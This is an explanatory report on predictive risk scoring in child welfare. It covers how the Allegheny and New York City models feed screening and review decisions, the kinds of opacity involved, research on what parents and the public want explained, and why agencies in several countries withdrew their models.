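# Public acceptance of opaque risk models in child welfare, and documenting how their results were reached

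## How a report is screened and where a risk score enters

A predictive risk model in child welfare is a statistical model that uses past records to estimate how likely a later event is for a child reported to the authorities. The event may be removal (taking the child into foster or other care, normally by court order) or a confirmed finding of abuse. The model produces a risk score, which is a number or rank for the child or the report. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), the first American model of this sort for hotline calls. New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) has used a different model since May 2018.

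Supporters argue that the scores help overloaded staff notice the children in most danger. Critics argue that the scores count poverty and earlier contact with the agency as evidence against parents. Much of the dispute is about opacity, meaning that the people concerned cannot trace how a model reached its results. The usual remedy is model documentation, a record of the model's purpose, data, method, tests, limits and use. To judge that record, a reader needs to know which decision the score feeds, who sees it, and what can happen to the family afterwards.

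### From the hotline call to the courtroom

Suppose a school nurse in Pittsburgh calls the county's hotline about two siblings, aged five and nine, who keep arriving hungry and unwashed. A call screener takes the report and will recommend whether to investigate it. According to an April 2024 research summary from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the screener records the allegation, the children, the alleged perpetrator and other people connected with them. The screener then confirms the details with the nurse and against official records, and adds any household members the nurse left out. The blog Child Welfare Monitor explains that in federal statistics the nurse's call is a "referral" and becomes a "report" only once the agency accepts it, which makes published rates easy to misread.

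Pennsylvania sorts these calls into two tracks. Child protective services covers physical and sexual abuse, and the county investigates all of those calls without using the AFST (Associated Press, 2017). General protective services covers the rest, which is mostly neglect. NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System’s Struggle* lists inadequate housing and poor hygiene among its examples. General protective services made up 79 percent of the county's referrals in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

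The nurse's call falls under general protective services, so the county may legally investigate or dismiss it. This decision is called screening. Staff either screen the report in, which leads to an investigation, or screen it out. The screener first checks the names of everyone involved against the county's Data Warehouse, which holds records on people who have used its services, and runs the AFST, which returns a score from 1 to 20. The screener then makes a recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision. The office makes more than 80 of these decisions a day.

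Agencies differ a good deal in the share of reports they accept. In 2024, they accepted 47.1 percent nationally and 73.4 percent in Missouri, according to federal figures quoted in *When Help Comes Home, Part 4* (Project Milk Carton, 2026).

After a screen-in, a different worker investigates the family. Nationally, investigators find about one in six children in accepted reports to be victims, according to the same federal figures. When the investigation ends, child welfare staff decide whether to open a case, which brings continuing contact and services. Many investigations end without one. Since 2023, Allegheny has offered help such as transportation and in-home support during investigations. In fiscal year 2024-25 it helped 1,759 families this way and opened no case for 1,383 of them, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan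 & Budget* (2025). The county credits the early help, but its figure has no comparison group, and some of those families would presumably have avoided a case anyway.

Removal is a further step again. Staff can ask for it, but normally a judge has to order it.

### What the AFST score sets in motion

Under rules the county published in April 2024, a score of 18 to 20 in a household with at least one child under 16 puts the report under a "high-risk protocol." The screener's software then shows that label instead of the score and sets the default decision to screen-in. If every child is at least seven, a score of 1 to 12 brings up a "low-risk protocol" and a default of screen-out. Other reports have no default.

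The default therefore depends partly on age. If the two siblings score 19, the default is to investigate. If they score 9, there is no default because the younger one is five, but once that child is seven, the same score would make screening out the default. A score of 15 sets no default at any age. The high-risk label also hides less than it seems to, because a screener who knows the rules can tell that the score is 18, 19 or 20.

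Intake supervisors may override either default, and the department wrote in 2024 that they do so regularly. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff followed the automatic screen-in for 61 percent of the reports that the tool flagged, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' 2019 evaluation summary. Yet in an older version of its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, the county used the phrase "mandatory screen in" and wrote that it must investigate such allegations. Staff evidently did not treat the screen-in as mandatory, so the word is best read as "default" in older documents about the AFST.

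In 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* shows that the tool is still in use and supports both screeners and supervisors. The page is consistent with the 2024 rules, but it lists no thresholds, age limits or defaults, so it doesn't establish that those rules still apply. A careful writer would date them to April 2024 and ask the county for the current ones. The page also describes the score as an estimate of "harm," although the developers trained the model to predict court-ordered removal.

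After a supervisor screens a report in, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. The score therefore cannot directly influence the finding, the opening of a case or a removal, and the department concludes that it cannot affect them at all. But the score helps determine which families are investigated, and those are the families about whom all the later decisions are made.

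### Ranking investigations that are already open

In New York the score comes later, after the decision to investigate. The ACS model runs on the tenth day of an investigation. For each child involved, it estimates the likelihood of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse (one that investigators have confirmed) within the next 24 months, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). The highest figure for any child becomes the score for the whole investigation, and the model ranks investigations by that score.

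A quality assurance unit reviews cases starting from the top of the list. It can review about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 investigations a year, or 6 percent. Reviewers look for gaps in the required documentation and practice. When they find one, they speak with the field office running the investigation and check that it has closed the gap. The city says that, apart from choosing these cases, it does not use the model in decisions about services or interventions. ACS does not give the scores to reviewers or investigators, but a reviewer who knows how the unit picks its cases can infer that a family ranks near the top.

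An AFST score can influence whether a family is investigated at all, while the ACS model adds a second review to an investigation that is happening regardless. That review might catch a careless accusation as well as a missed danger, but it is still extra scrutiny, and the family does not take part in it. In its 2025 update, ACS extended the model to families on a separate track, Collaborative Assessment, Response, Engagement & Support, because a growing share of cases now goes there.

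Scores can also enter at other points. One of the six algorithmic tools ACS reported for 2025 ranks families in prevention services by their likelihood of applying for a homeless shelter, as one way to find candidates for 100 housing vouchers. In Allegheny, a score can exist before anyone has made a report. The county's Hello Baby program uses a predictive model to pick out parents of newborns for voluntary support, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Children, Youth and Families*.

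### How a model differs from a checklist

Most American agencies still assess risk with forms that workers fill in, according to the Administration for Children and Families' *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a federal issue brief that favors replacing the forms. The best-known set is Structured Decision Making (SDM), and about two thirds of states use some version of its risk assessment.

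The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky* described the state's SDM intake form in October 2026. The worker first pre-screens the report and checks for grounds to screen it out automatically. The worker then considers the types of maltreatment alleged and reaches a preliminary decision, which may need consultation before it becomes final. Further questions determine how fast the agency must respond. The intake form is used to decide whether the caller's account meets the agency's criteria, while SDM's separate risk assessment uses preset questions and weights to estimate the likelihood of future trouble.

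Developers of a predictive model start with old reports whose outcomes they already know (nearly 77,000 for the first AFST), search the records for facts that tended to go with the outcome, and let a statistical procedure set the weights. For a new report, the software fetches the same kinds of facts from the database and applies the weights without input from the worker. The nurse's description of two hungry children would fill in much of an intake checklist, while the AFST draws on administrative records about the family, and the screener has to weigh the two together. But FREOPP, a think tank that supports predictive models, notes that many of them also use details from the caller or from the first days of an investigation.

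Allegheny used neither kind of tool before 2016. Screeners looked through the records by hand, and a county analysis found that they screened out 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones. The department objects that checklists have to be short and contain subjective items, that workers make mistakes in them, and that they have rarely been tested on local families.

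It also cites a 2018 comparison from California between the 7 percent of children whom a predictive model ranked highest and an equally large group who scored highest on the SDM risk assessment. Of the model's group, 74.9 percent later went into foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of the SDM group, and 33.0 percent later had a substantiated allegation of abuse, compared with 12.8 percent. These differences are large, but Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, who took part in the comparison, also belonged to the team that built the AFST. Both outcomes also record what agencies and courts did, which is not quite the same as what happened to the children.

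A checklist lets a parent's lawyer read the questions, see the answers and dispute a particular one, but the questions themselves may not be good. The Kentucky staff said common critiques of their state's intake process include its failure to link repeated reports and to distinguish poverty from neglect. A model that retrieves a family's history could help with repeated reports. There is much less reason to expect it to distinguish poverty from neglect, because its records come from workers who also had difficulty telling them apart.

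### Four kinds of opacity

People who call a risk model a "black box" may mean any of four problems, and an agency can fix one without fixing the other three.

A family may never learn that a model scored it. Allegheny tells the public that the AFST exists, but it does not share a family's score beyond call screening. The investigator who visits the two siblings could not tell their mother the score, or whether it had any part in the visit, because the investigator does not know.

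*Design withheld.* People know that a model exists but cannot find out what is in it. New York's 2026 disclosure describes the ACS model's method only as "machine learning" and its inputs only as administrative data about past and current child welfare involvement. According to Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), a 2025 investigation by the news organization The Markup revealed that the model used 279 variables. They included the mother's age and the family's neighborhood. ACS has reported retraining the model during 2025, and the disclosure does not list the variables, so readers cannot use it to check whether the model still uses those 279.

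Publishing every variable would not make a model easy to understand. The AFST uses more than 100 predictive factors, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), and few people could hold that many weights in mind at once. In its 2024 summary, the department wrote about keeping public confidence when an algorithm is "too complex to explain to affected stakeholders."

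Someone can understand how a model works in general without knowing why a particular family scored 18. That requires a case explanation, an account of which facts raised or lowered the family's score, and by how much. Even the call screeners who used the AFST lacked one, so parents had little way of knowing the reasons for a score. In 2022 interviews, summarized by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, Anna Kawakami and colleagues found that screeners did not know which data went into a score or how the model weighted them. Some ran the tool again with slightly different data to see what would change.

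### Where agencies use such models in 2026

The fullest current lists come from two organizations that promote the models, Safe and Stable Futures and FREOPP. Together with New York's own disclosure they give these places:

| Place | What the score supports |
|---|---|
| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | Screening of hotline reports |
| Northampton County, Pennsylvania | Screening and quality assurance |
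| Arapahoe, Douglas and Larimer Counties, Colorado | Screening, in-home services and foster care oversight |
| Idaho, statewide | Central intake and supervision of investigations |
| Los Angeles County, California | Supervision of investigations |
| New York City | Choice of open investigations for review |

Lists of adopters soon go out of date. StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* listed Oregon as an adopter in December 2025, although the state's human services department had halted its screening model in 2022. Counts also depend on which kinds of tools are included. The ACLU's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021) found predictive tools in at least 11 states, but it included tools that rate locations as well as tools that rate children.

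According to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*, the federal government has awarded $6 million for three-year pilots in ten more jurisdictions: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee Creek Nation. The planned start date is September 30, 2026. Only some of the pilots will sort hotline calls. Others concern foster placements or caseworkers' paperwork, where any score would affect a family at a different stage.

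## Why people object to a score without reasons

Suppose the two siblings in Pittsburgh score 19 and an investigator visits their mother. She may object that the county got a fact wrong, that nobody has told her what she did, that the model raised the score because she is poor, or that no one will take responsibility for the decision. She may also object to the visit itself, whatever prompted it. Explaining the score would help with only some of these complaints, so an agency that treats them all as requests for transparency will probably write the wrong document.

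Supporters of the models reply that human screeners are opaque too. FREOPP argues that staff without a model depend on partial records, local habit and memory. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, although critical of risk scores, cites research showing that caseworkers' impressions of a family's risk vary widely and are influenced by the race and gender of both workers and families.

The best support for this reply comes from Allegheny's own figures from before the AFST, when screeners screened out 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones. On the web page that gives these figures, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services does not explain how it ranked the risk. If it used a model, the figures show how often screeners disagreed with that model, and a screener who had just heard a caller describe the children may sometimes have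 had good reason to disagree. The figures also measure poor or inconsistent decisions rather than opacity, and a person can decide badly while giving full reasons. Still, the county also found that screeners differed in their decisions, so it would be unfair to compare the AFST with careful, consistent human judgment that Allegheny did not have.

### Errors that a parent cannot see

Records contain ordinary errors. A clerk may add a record of another woman's drug treatment to the mother's file, or an allegation against a former boyfriend may stay there years after he moved out. If such an entry raised her score, she would have to know that it existed and that it affected the score before she could ask anyone to correct it.

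The same entry could also mislead a screener who read the file by hand, without her realizing it. But she might notice that something doesn't fit, and another screener might read the file differently next time. The model will apply the wrong entry the same way whenever someone calls about the family. Staff can still catch the mistake after the score appears, but this is harder when they don't know which records produced it.

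*Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports on workshops with parents and child welfare workers. Some participants wanted data that would help parents' advocates check an agency's claims about the parents, which is more a request to see the file than to see the mathematics. *Ethical considerations in research when building predictive risk modelling* (Villumsen, Rosholm and colleagues, 2024) describes a Danish team's design that comes close to meeting this request. Their model scores a child from 1 to 10 and comes with a sheet listing every input, and they intended it to be visible in meetings between social workers and families. A parent could spot a wrong entry on the sheet without knowing how much it affected the score. The team planned a randomized trial, but legal problems stopped it, and no family has used the sheet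 in a real case.

### An accusation without grounds

If a school nurse reports that children keep arriving hungry and unwashed, their mother can respond by showing the investigator the kitchen or explaining that the water was off for a week. A risk score of 19 means that her family's records resemble those of families from which courts later removed children unusually often. It includes no claim about anything she did, so she can't answer it in the same way.

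Parents in the workshops objected to being judged by other people's records. One thought it unfair to infer from her neighbors' cases that she would probably have a case too. Another said it made no sense to judge a parent's fitness by "past somebody else's history."

A case explanation would help, though perhaps less than its advocates hope. Suppose the mother learns from it that her score is high mainly because of four earlier reports. She cannot deny that the reports were made, even if investigators found nothing each time. She would understand the score better and could argue that the reports deserve little weight, but she would still have no allegation to rebut.

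An agency visit is a serious matter in itself. One mother in the workshops described workers stripping her child naked and going through her cabinets. A parent who has been through that has a strong claim to know why the agency came, even if she does not need to rebut the score. Supporters can fairly argue that she doesn't, because the investigator never sees the score and has to work from what the nurse said.

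At roundtables in March 2019, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, asked data scientists, executives and lawyers to compare AI and human explanations of decisions. The ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019) reports that some participants thought people were demanding more detail from AI than they accept from human decision-makers. Others wanted a higher standard for AI, because people tend to give self-serving explanations that misrepresent how they decided.

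It is reasonable to suspect that screeners give self-serving reasons, but a parent's lawyer can use even those. If the screener wrote that there was no food in the house, the lawyer can find out whether there was, while a score alone gives the lawyer no such claim to check.

### Whether poverty or race counted

Most child welfare models leave out race as a variable, but that does not rule out racial bias. Ashleigh Washington, a doctoral researcher at the City University of New York, examined more than 1,200 pages of public records, contracts and internal presentations about the ACS model. In *Calculated Risks*, Washington (2026) concluded that zip code, use of services and case history act as proxies for race.

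A case explanation could show a mother whether her neighborhood or her use of public services raised her score, but not why she has more earlier reports than a richer mother whose home is just as chaotic. If teachers and neighbors report poor families more readily, the records are biased before the model uses them, and the explanation will list the result as "prior reports." Detecting that bias requires comparing many families, so answering this objection requires statistics by race and income as well as reasons for the individual score.

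On this point, the comparison with human screeners favors the models' supporters. Human bias also shows up mainly in statistics, because a screener is unlikely to know, let alone admit, that a family's race tipped a decision. In its April 2024 research summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites an estimate that, among the highest-risk referrals, the AFST cut the gap between Black and white children's screen-in rates from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Two of the three researchers behind the estimate helped build the tool, but few agencies could produce any such measurement for their screeners' hunches.

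However, the model depends partly on those hunches. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* warns that workers' bias may be embedded in the scores, behind a "veneer of standardization." A smaller gap between Black and white children also does not show whether the agency investigates too many poor families of every race.

### Who answers for the decision

When a screener decides without a model, a parent knows whose judgment to complain about. When a model is used, the screener can point to the score, the supervisor to the default, and the county to the developers, who can reply that staff always had discretion. A mother in the workshops rejected such excuses, saying, "Computers don't make decisions; people make decisions and program the computers." Workers, by contrast, feared that if they disagreed with a high score and a child then died, the agency could blame them for ignoring the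 tool.

Screeners working without a model were hard to hold accountable too, because they followed no set rule that anyone could inspect. A model applies a single rule, which an auditor can test on thousands of past cases. This is a real advantage over human screeners, but only if the agency allows the testing. A closed model still carries the risk of widespread error, since a badly chosen threshold affects every family in the county, while one screener's odd habit affects only the calls that screener takes.

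Before Allegheny County launched the AFST, it obtained an outside ethics review from Tim Dare, a philosopher, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of child and family studies. According to the county's Department of Human Services, they found the tool ethically appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than the alternatives, and thought that not using the most accurate measure would raise ethical problems of its own. Their argument is serious because a wrong screen-out can leave a child in danger. It supports having the tool, but it doesn't establish who must answer when the tool is wrong. For that, the public needs test results and the names of the officials who chose the thresholds and the outcome it predicts, neither of which would appear in a list of the facts behind one family's score.

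### What affected families told researchers

The earliest of the main studies, *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019), was based on workshops in the United States with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare, agency employees and service providers. It also has the closest ties to the developers, as its researchers included Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, who helped build the AFST. The researchers found that general distrust of the existing system contributed significantly to people's discomfort with algorithms, and they proposed greater transparency and better communication as remedies.

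*Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020), a set of slides from a talk on the workshops, reports how participants reacted to an offer of supportive services, such as home visits, for young mothers. Participants approved of the offer. When the wording included a 1 in 5 chance that mothers like them would have their child removed, participants took it as a threat, and they took a 4 in 5 chance as a bigger threat. They were wholly opposed to any mention of a statistical tool in that setting. The exercise suggests that a probability of removal is not a reason, and that parents hear it as a statement of what the agency might do to them. An agency would be wrong to conclude that it should keep quiet about the tool.

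Stapleton and colleagues, working independently of any agency, asked whether agencies should use these models at all. They held seven workshops over Zoom with 35 participants. Fourteen said they were parents who had been through the system, and 20 had worked for an agency or studied child social work; some belonged to both groups. Each session began with a ten-minute explanation of how the models work. Of the 32 people who answered the survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Twenty-six did not trust child protection agencies to make unbiased decisions, and one did.

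The researchers recruited participants through their contacts and an organization for affected parents, and most were Black or Latina women in New York or California. Recruiting this way helped the researchers hear from people whom agencies seldom consult, but it is a poor way to estimate how common those people's views are. Few participants were former foster youth, who might see the risk of a missed case differently. Workers often agreed with the parents' criticism, which surprised the researchers.

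The two teams drew different lessons from similar distrust. Stapleton and colleagues write that their participants "did not ask for 'greater transparency'" but for rules on how agencies may use the models, better evaluation, and more decisions in the hands of affected communities. Some of the difference probably comes from the questions. Brown and colleagues were working with an agency that was developing a model, and they asked about specific design choices, which invites suggestions for improvement. The teams don't seem to be opposing groups of researchers, since Alexandra Chouldechova co-wrote both papers. The study by Stapleton and colleagues also doesn't show that parents are indifferent to reasons. Its participants wanted to check what agencies claimed about them, and they wanted neighborhood and demographic data removed from the models, which nobody can verify without knowing what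 data the models use.

In its 2024 summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services rejected much of this criticism, writing that the responses reflected concerns about the AFST that "did not appear justified." It complained that the researchers had not shown participants the evidence that such tools reduce racial gaps, and that some comments concerned the child welfare system as a whole.

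The complaint about the system is plainly correct, but the one about evidence is weaker because the three studies in the county's own table of racial gaps date from December 2022 to June 2023, after the workshop paper came out. Two of them concern Allegheny and the third a county in Colorado, while most of the participants lived in New York or California. Some of the concerns also aren't factual claims. No finding about racial gaps can show that a parent is mistaken to think the money spent on a model should go to families. The county did concede that fear of a "black box" is understandable, and that the objections show how hard it is to assure the public that agencies won't misuse algorithms.

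Washington conducted 39 interviews with 12 Black parents whom the ACS model had classed as high risk. They described "feeling" the model's judgment in the services they had to accept, in their dealings with caseworkers, and in risk-based decisions they could not see. Some said that being flagged had moved them up the queue for public housing. Others described coercion during investigations, particularly where there was domestic violence.

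If ACS withholds the scores from investigators, as it says it does, much of what the parents felt may have come from an ordinary investigation, but neither they nor an outsider can tell. This opacity also hurts the agency, because parents can attribute any harsh treatment to a model they cannot inspect, and the agency cannot easily show them that they are wrong.

### What the wider public wants explained

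Most people will never face a child welfare investigation, but they vote for and pay for the agencies. The most careful study of what they want from explanations is *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021). It reports the results of two citizens' juries, in which ordinary people heard evidence for several days before voting. The juries helped the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, prepare guidance on explaining AI decisions.

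The two juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each sat for five days in February 2019. Each had 18 members chosen to resemble the English population. The jurors heard expert witnesses argue for accuracy and for explanation, then chose among three imaginary systems in four settings. The criminal justice setting concerned which offenders the police should send to a rehabilitation program instead of prosecuting. The table shows the share of the 36 jurors who chose each system.

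| Setting | Full explanation, 75% accurate | Partial explanation, 85% accurate | No explanation, 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Kidney transplant matching | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Job recruitment | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Criminal justice | 42% | 36% | 22% |

In the criminal justice case, 28 of the 36 jurors gave up at least ten points of accuracy to get some explanation. Jurors who wanted reasons in the two non-medical cases said people could use them to challenge a decision, to do better next time, or "to prove there is no bias." One juror thought accuracy mattered less in those cases because the data were so subjective.

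The jurors did not consider a child protection case. Hotline screening resembles the criminal justice case because the state uses its power over someone based on records that other officials wrote, but it also resembles the stroke case because a mistake or delay can kill. Jurors might therefore have divided more evenly over hotline screening, and it would be rash to apply either result to it.

The choice was also artificial, as the organizers acknowledged. They made up the accuracy figures to force a decision, and real models may not require such a large trade-off. When Villumsen and colleagues compared methods on Danish data, they tested how often each gave a higher risk to a child who later went into care than to one who did not. A relatively simple statistical model did so about 84 percent of the time, and the complex one they preferred did so about 86 percent of the time. That measure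 isn't the same as the jurors' "accuracy," but the gap was two points, compared with 20 between the jurors' options of 75 and 95 percent.

Only one juror thought an AI system should explain a decision that a human normally would not explain. On the other jurors' view, a family's claim to an explanation of its score depends on whether it would expect a screener to give reasons. An agency that has never explained its screening decisions could use this view to defend unexplained scores, but that defense would rest on its own past practice of not giving reasons.

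*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in all. In the first, 170 Americans rated how important it was that an AI system be explainable, even if it was accurate, across 20 uses. The typical rating was 4 out of 5, and reviewing parole got a 5. Half the participants read that the system made the decision and half that it only made a recommendation, but their ratings did not differ significantly. People in the study wanted reasons for a recommendation about as much as for a decision, which matters for agencies that defend an unexplained score by stressing that a human makes the final decision.

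When explanation and accuracy conflicted, however, participants put accuracy first, especially when the stakes were high. The jurors in the criminal justice case tended to favor explanation. They had heard expert witnesses and discussed the case in groups before voting, which may account for some of the difference. Both studies measured what people value, not whether receiving an explanation makes them trust a government algorithm more, so an agency cannot cite them as proof that publishing reasons will win it support.

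Surveys of the general public can also obscure the views of the people affected. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain about AI in decisions on welfare benefits. Benefit recipients were more skeptical than non-recipients. Non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust, even when the researchers paid them to guess accurately. If the same holds for child welfare, a councillor who has never been investigated will tend to underestimate how much families mind.

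Recent polls seldom separate child protection from other services. Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reported on a British survey of more than 2,000 adults by Nesta, an innovation charity. It found that 40 percent trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly and 41 percent thought AI dangerous and unfit for public services. The questions covered social care along with health, transport and education. Results from an experiment that Gibbons (2025) registered in July 2025, in *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care*, would be more useful to an agency than any poll about AI in general. In the experiment, British adults are told that a council wants a program that learns from past cases to help social workers with reports of possible abuse, and they then compare two versions of the system.

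### Objections that an explanation would not meet

Some people would object to the score even if they fully understood it. A mother who thinks the agency already watches poor families too closely will not change her mind when she learns which records it used. She may well object more, because she will see how many records the agency holds. In workshops held by Stapleton and colleagues, participants worried that models would lead agencies to open more investigations and keep families involved for longer. An agency could answer that worry only by showing that it investigates fewer families, or by limiting what it may do with the scores.

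Others object to the factors the models use. A model that predicts removal mainly counts things that went wrong, and several participants wanted it to count what parents do to keep their children safe. One administrator suggested replacing the label "high risk" with "high need." Many other participants thought the wording mattered less than who applied the label and what they would do next.

Some people object to the child welfare system itself, so a clearer explanation of the score would not answer their objection. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the AFST, reports that researchers increasingly call child welfare the "family regulation system," arguing that it often responds to poverty with punishment instead of support. Children's Rights' *Data and Automation in the Family Policing System* goes further, comparing the reduction of families to numbers with the way absentee plantation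 owners monitored enslaved people.

However, some people judge a model separately from the agency that uses it. In one workshop, the four participants, all child welfare workers, agreed that abolishing the system would be best, but two would have kept the predictive tools. A parent in another workshop wanted to reform the agencies but abolish the models completely.

People also distrust the agencies for reasons that predate any algorithm. Jill Duerr Berrick, in an essay that Laris (2026) published as *Child Welfare's Legitimacy Crisis*, argues that public confidence in an institution depends on whether people think officials have their interests at heart, decide fairly and solve the problem at hand. A case explanation is evidence about fairness, because it can show whether a screener had grounds. It gives a parent little reason to believe that officials have her interests at heart, and none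 to believe that an investigation will help her children.

Many workshop participants wanted a say in whether the agency uses a model at all. A local law could give them one by requiring elected representatives to approve such tools, like the laws some American cities have considered for police surveillance. Parents and teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, organized without such a law and blocked an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system.

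## Why some agencies withdrew their models

Officials usually decide whether an agency uses a risk model, not the parents and caseworkers who object to it. Since 2014, officials in New Zealand, the United States, Denmark, Britain and Japan have stopped or shelved models meant to find children in danger. Secrecy alone does not explain these decisions, because the most secretive models did not always go first and the best-documented ones did not always last. The table compares the five withdrawn models with the fullest history to two that counties kept.

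| Place | What the model predicted | What the public knew | Evidence on accuracy | Outcome and official reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Confirmed maltreatment by age five | Nothing about the planned study until July 2015 | "Fair, approaching good" on past records | Minister stopped the study in 2014 as unethical |
| Illinois | Death or serious injury within two years | That the program existed, but not how it worked | Two deaths it failed to flag | Ended in 2017 because it "didn't seem to be predicting much" |
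| Gladsaxe, Denmark | Vulnerability in children up to six | Press accounts, partly wrong | None, because staff never finished it | Shelved in 2019 to protect residents' trust |
| Oregon | Removal within two years, or a later investigation | Method, variables and error rates | 79 percent for the removal model | Ended in 2022 to reduce disparities |
| Japan | Need for temporary custody, and repeat abuse | Test results in committee papers | Managers doubted 62 of 100 scores | Postponed as not accurate enough |
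| Allegheny County | Removal within two years | Method and evaluations | Staff disagreed with about a third of scores | Kept |
| Los Angeles County | Highest-risk open investigations | A pilot, with early figures by race | None reported during the pilot | Kept |

As far as has been reported, none of the seven agencies gave families the reasons for an individual score, so the lack of case explanations cannot account for why some withdrew their models and others did not. Only Illinois and Oregon switched off a model that staff were using on live cases. The other three cancelled theirs before reaching that stage, and it is much easier to cancel a plan than a working system.

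### A New Zealand study that ended before the public heard of it

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development commissioned the University of Auckland to find out whether a model could direct early help to families. The researchers used records of children who had contact with the benefit system before age two. The ministry's *Vulnerable children* (2012) reports that these children made up 83 percent of all those with confirmed maltreatment by age five. A later study for the ministry, *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* (2014), examined whether officials could score babies from linked government records.

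Officials then proposed to test the predictions by scoring all 60,000 children born in a year and observing them for two years, according to RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015). The scores would have drawn on maternity, benefit and child protection records, and staff would have linked new data about the children, their parents and their siblings every week or fortnight.

The study had a sound statistical reason to observe families without intervening. If social workers help the families with high scores, fewer of those children come to harm, and the predictions look less accurate than they were. But the design also meant that officials would have a list of newborns they believed to be in danger and offer them no extra help. The incoming minister, Anne Tolley, wrote on the briefing papers, "Not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats," according to the Otago Daily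 Times' *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*.

The Ministry of Social Development's *Predictive modelling questions and answers* explains that she objected to producing live scores and then providing only the usual services. *Governing by the Algorithm* (Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, 2022), a teaching case for public managers, says she read more into the proposal than the ministry had intended. The families would still have received ordinary services, but her objection holds even on the ministry's own description.

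The minister stopped the study in November 2014, but the public learned of it only in July 2015, when the Children's Commissioner said he doubted that an ethics committee would have approved it. The outcry therefore cannot have caused the decision, although later accounts often reverse the order. New Zealand continued to work on prediction, and in December 2014 the ministry approved work on a different use, helping social workers decide what to do about reports as they came in. Vine's *Predictive risk modelling trialled for child protection intake decision-making* (2017) notes that officials released papers on that project in October 2017 under the country's information law.

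### Scores that staff did not believe

Illinois bought its model, Rapid Safety Feedback, from Eckerd Connects, a Florida nonprofit, and its commercial partner, Mindshare Technology. The software gave each child named in an abuse allegation a score from 1 to 100. The contract barred the state from sharing details of how the tool worked or what data it used. Beverly Walker, director of the state's child welfare department, ended the $366,000 program in December 2017, according to the Chicago Tribune's *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says*.

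According to Gizmodo, the newspaper found that the software had given 4,100 children a "90 percent" chance of death or serious injury and 369 children a "100 percent" chance. Taken literally, the first figure means that about 3,700 of the 4,100 would die or be seriously injured within two years, which is implausibly high. Eckerd Connects explained that the model compared current cases with those of children who had died or suffered severe maltreatment. The company also said it regretted language suggesting that it could predict the probability of harm, according to the Associated Press' *Illinois child welfare to end use of predictive program*. A one-sentence explanation of what a score of 90 meant would have prevented the misreading, though it would not have improved the predictions.

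Walker's evidence that the predictions were poor is weaker than it sounds. The software failed to flag two children under the age of two who died after several allegations of abuse. Child deaths are so rare that even a useful model will miss some of them, and two misses cannot show how well it worked overall. Judging that would require comparing how often children with high and low scores came to harm. Eckerd stood by the model and blamed errors in the state's data, which it said the department had acknowledged. Consistent with that account, the department set out to change how it indexed and linked its investigations. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the department also considered seeking permission to keep records of unproven allegations, which would give families more old allegations on file to worry about.

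Politics also played some part. According to a newspaper report reproduced in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017), Walker's predecessor, George Sheldon, had made the program central to his promised reforms and had worked closely with Eckerd in Florida before his department gave Eckerd the contract. Walker, who inherited the program, had less reason to defend it.

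*A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment* (Kishimoto and Kudo, 2025) describes a more systematic check by Japan's Children and Families Agency. The agency's tool was meant to help child guidance centers decide whether to take a child into temporary custody. Staff would answer 91 set questions, and the software, trained on about 5,000 abuse records, would return scores from 0 to 100. The national government spent about 1 billion yen on the project from 2021.

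Centers in ten local authorities tried the tool on 100 past cases, and senior staff then judged the custody scores. They thought 13 were too high and 41 too low, and in 8 cases the tool gave a range too wide to use. Some of the faults were visible in the tool's questions, which let staff record that a child had an injury but not how bad it was. An official said the list also left out important signs such as weight loss. A pediatrician or an experienced caseworker could have found these gaps by reading the list before anyone trained a model on it.

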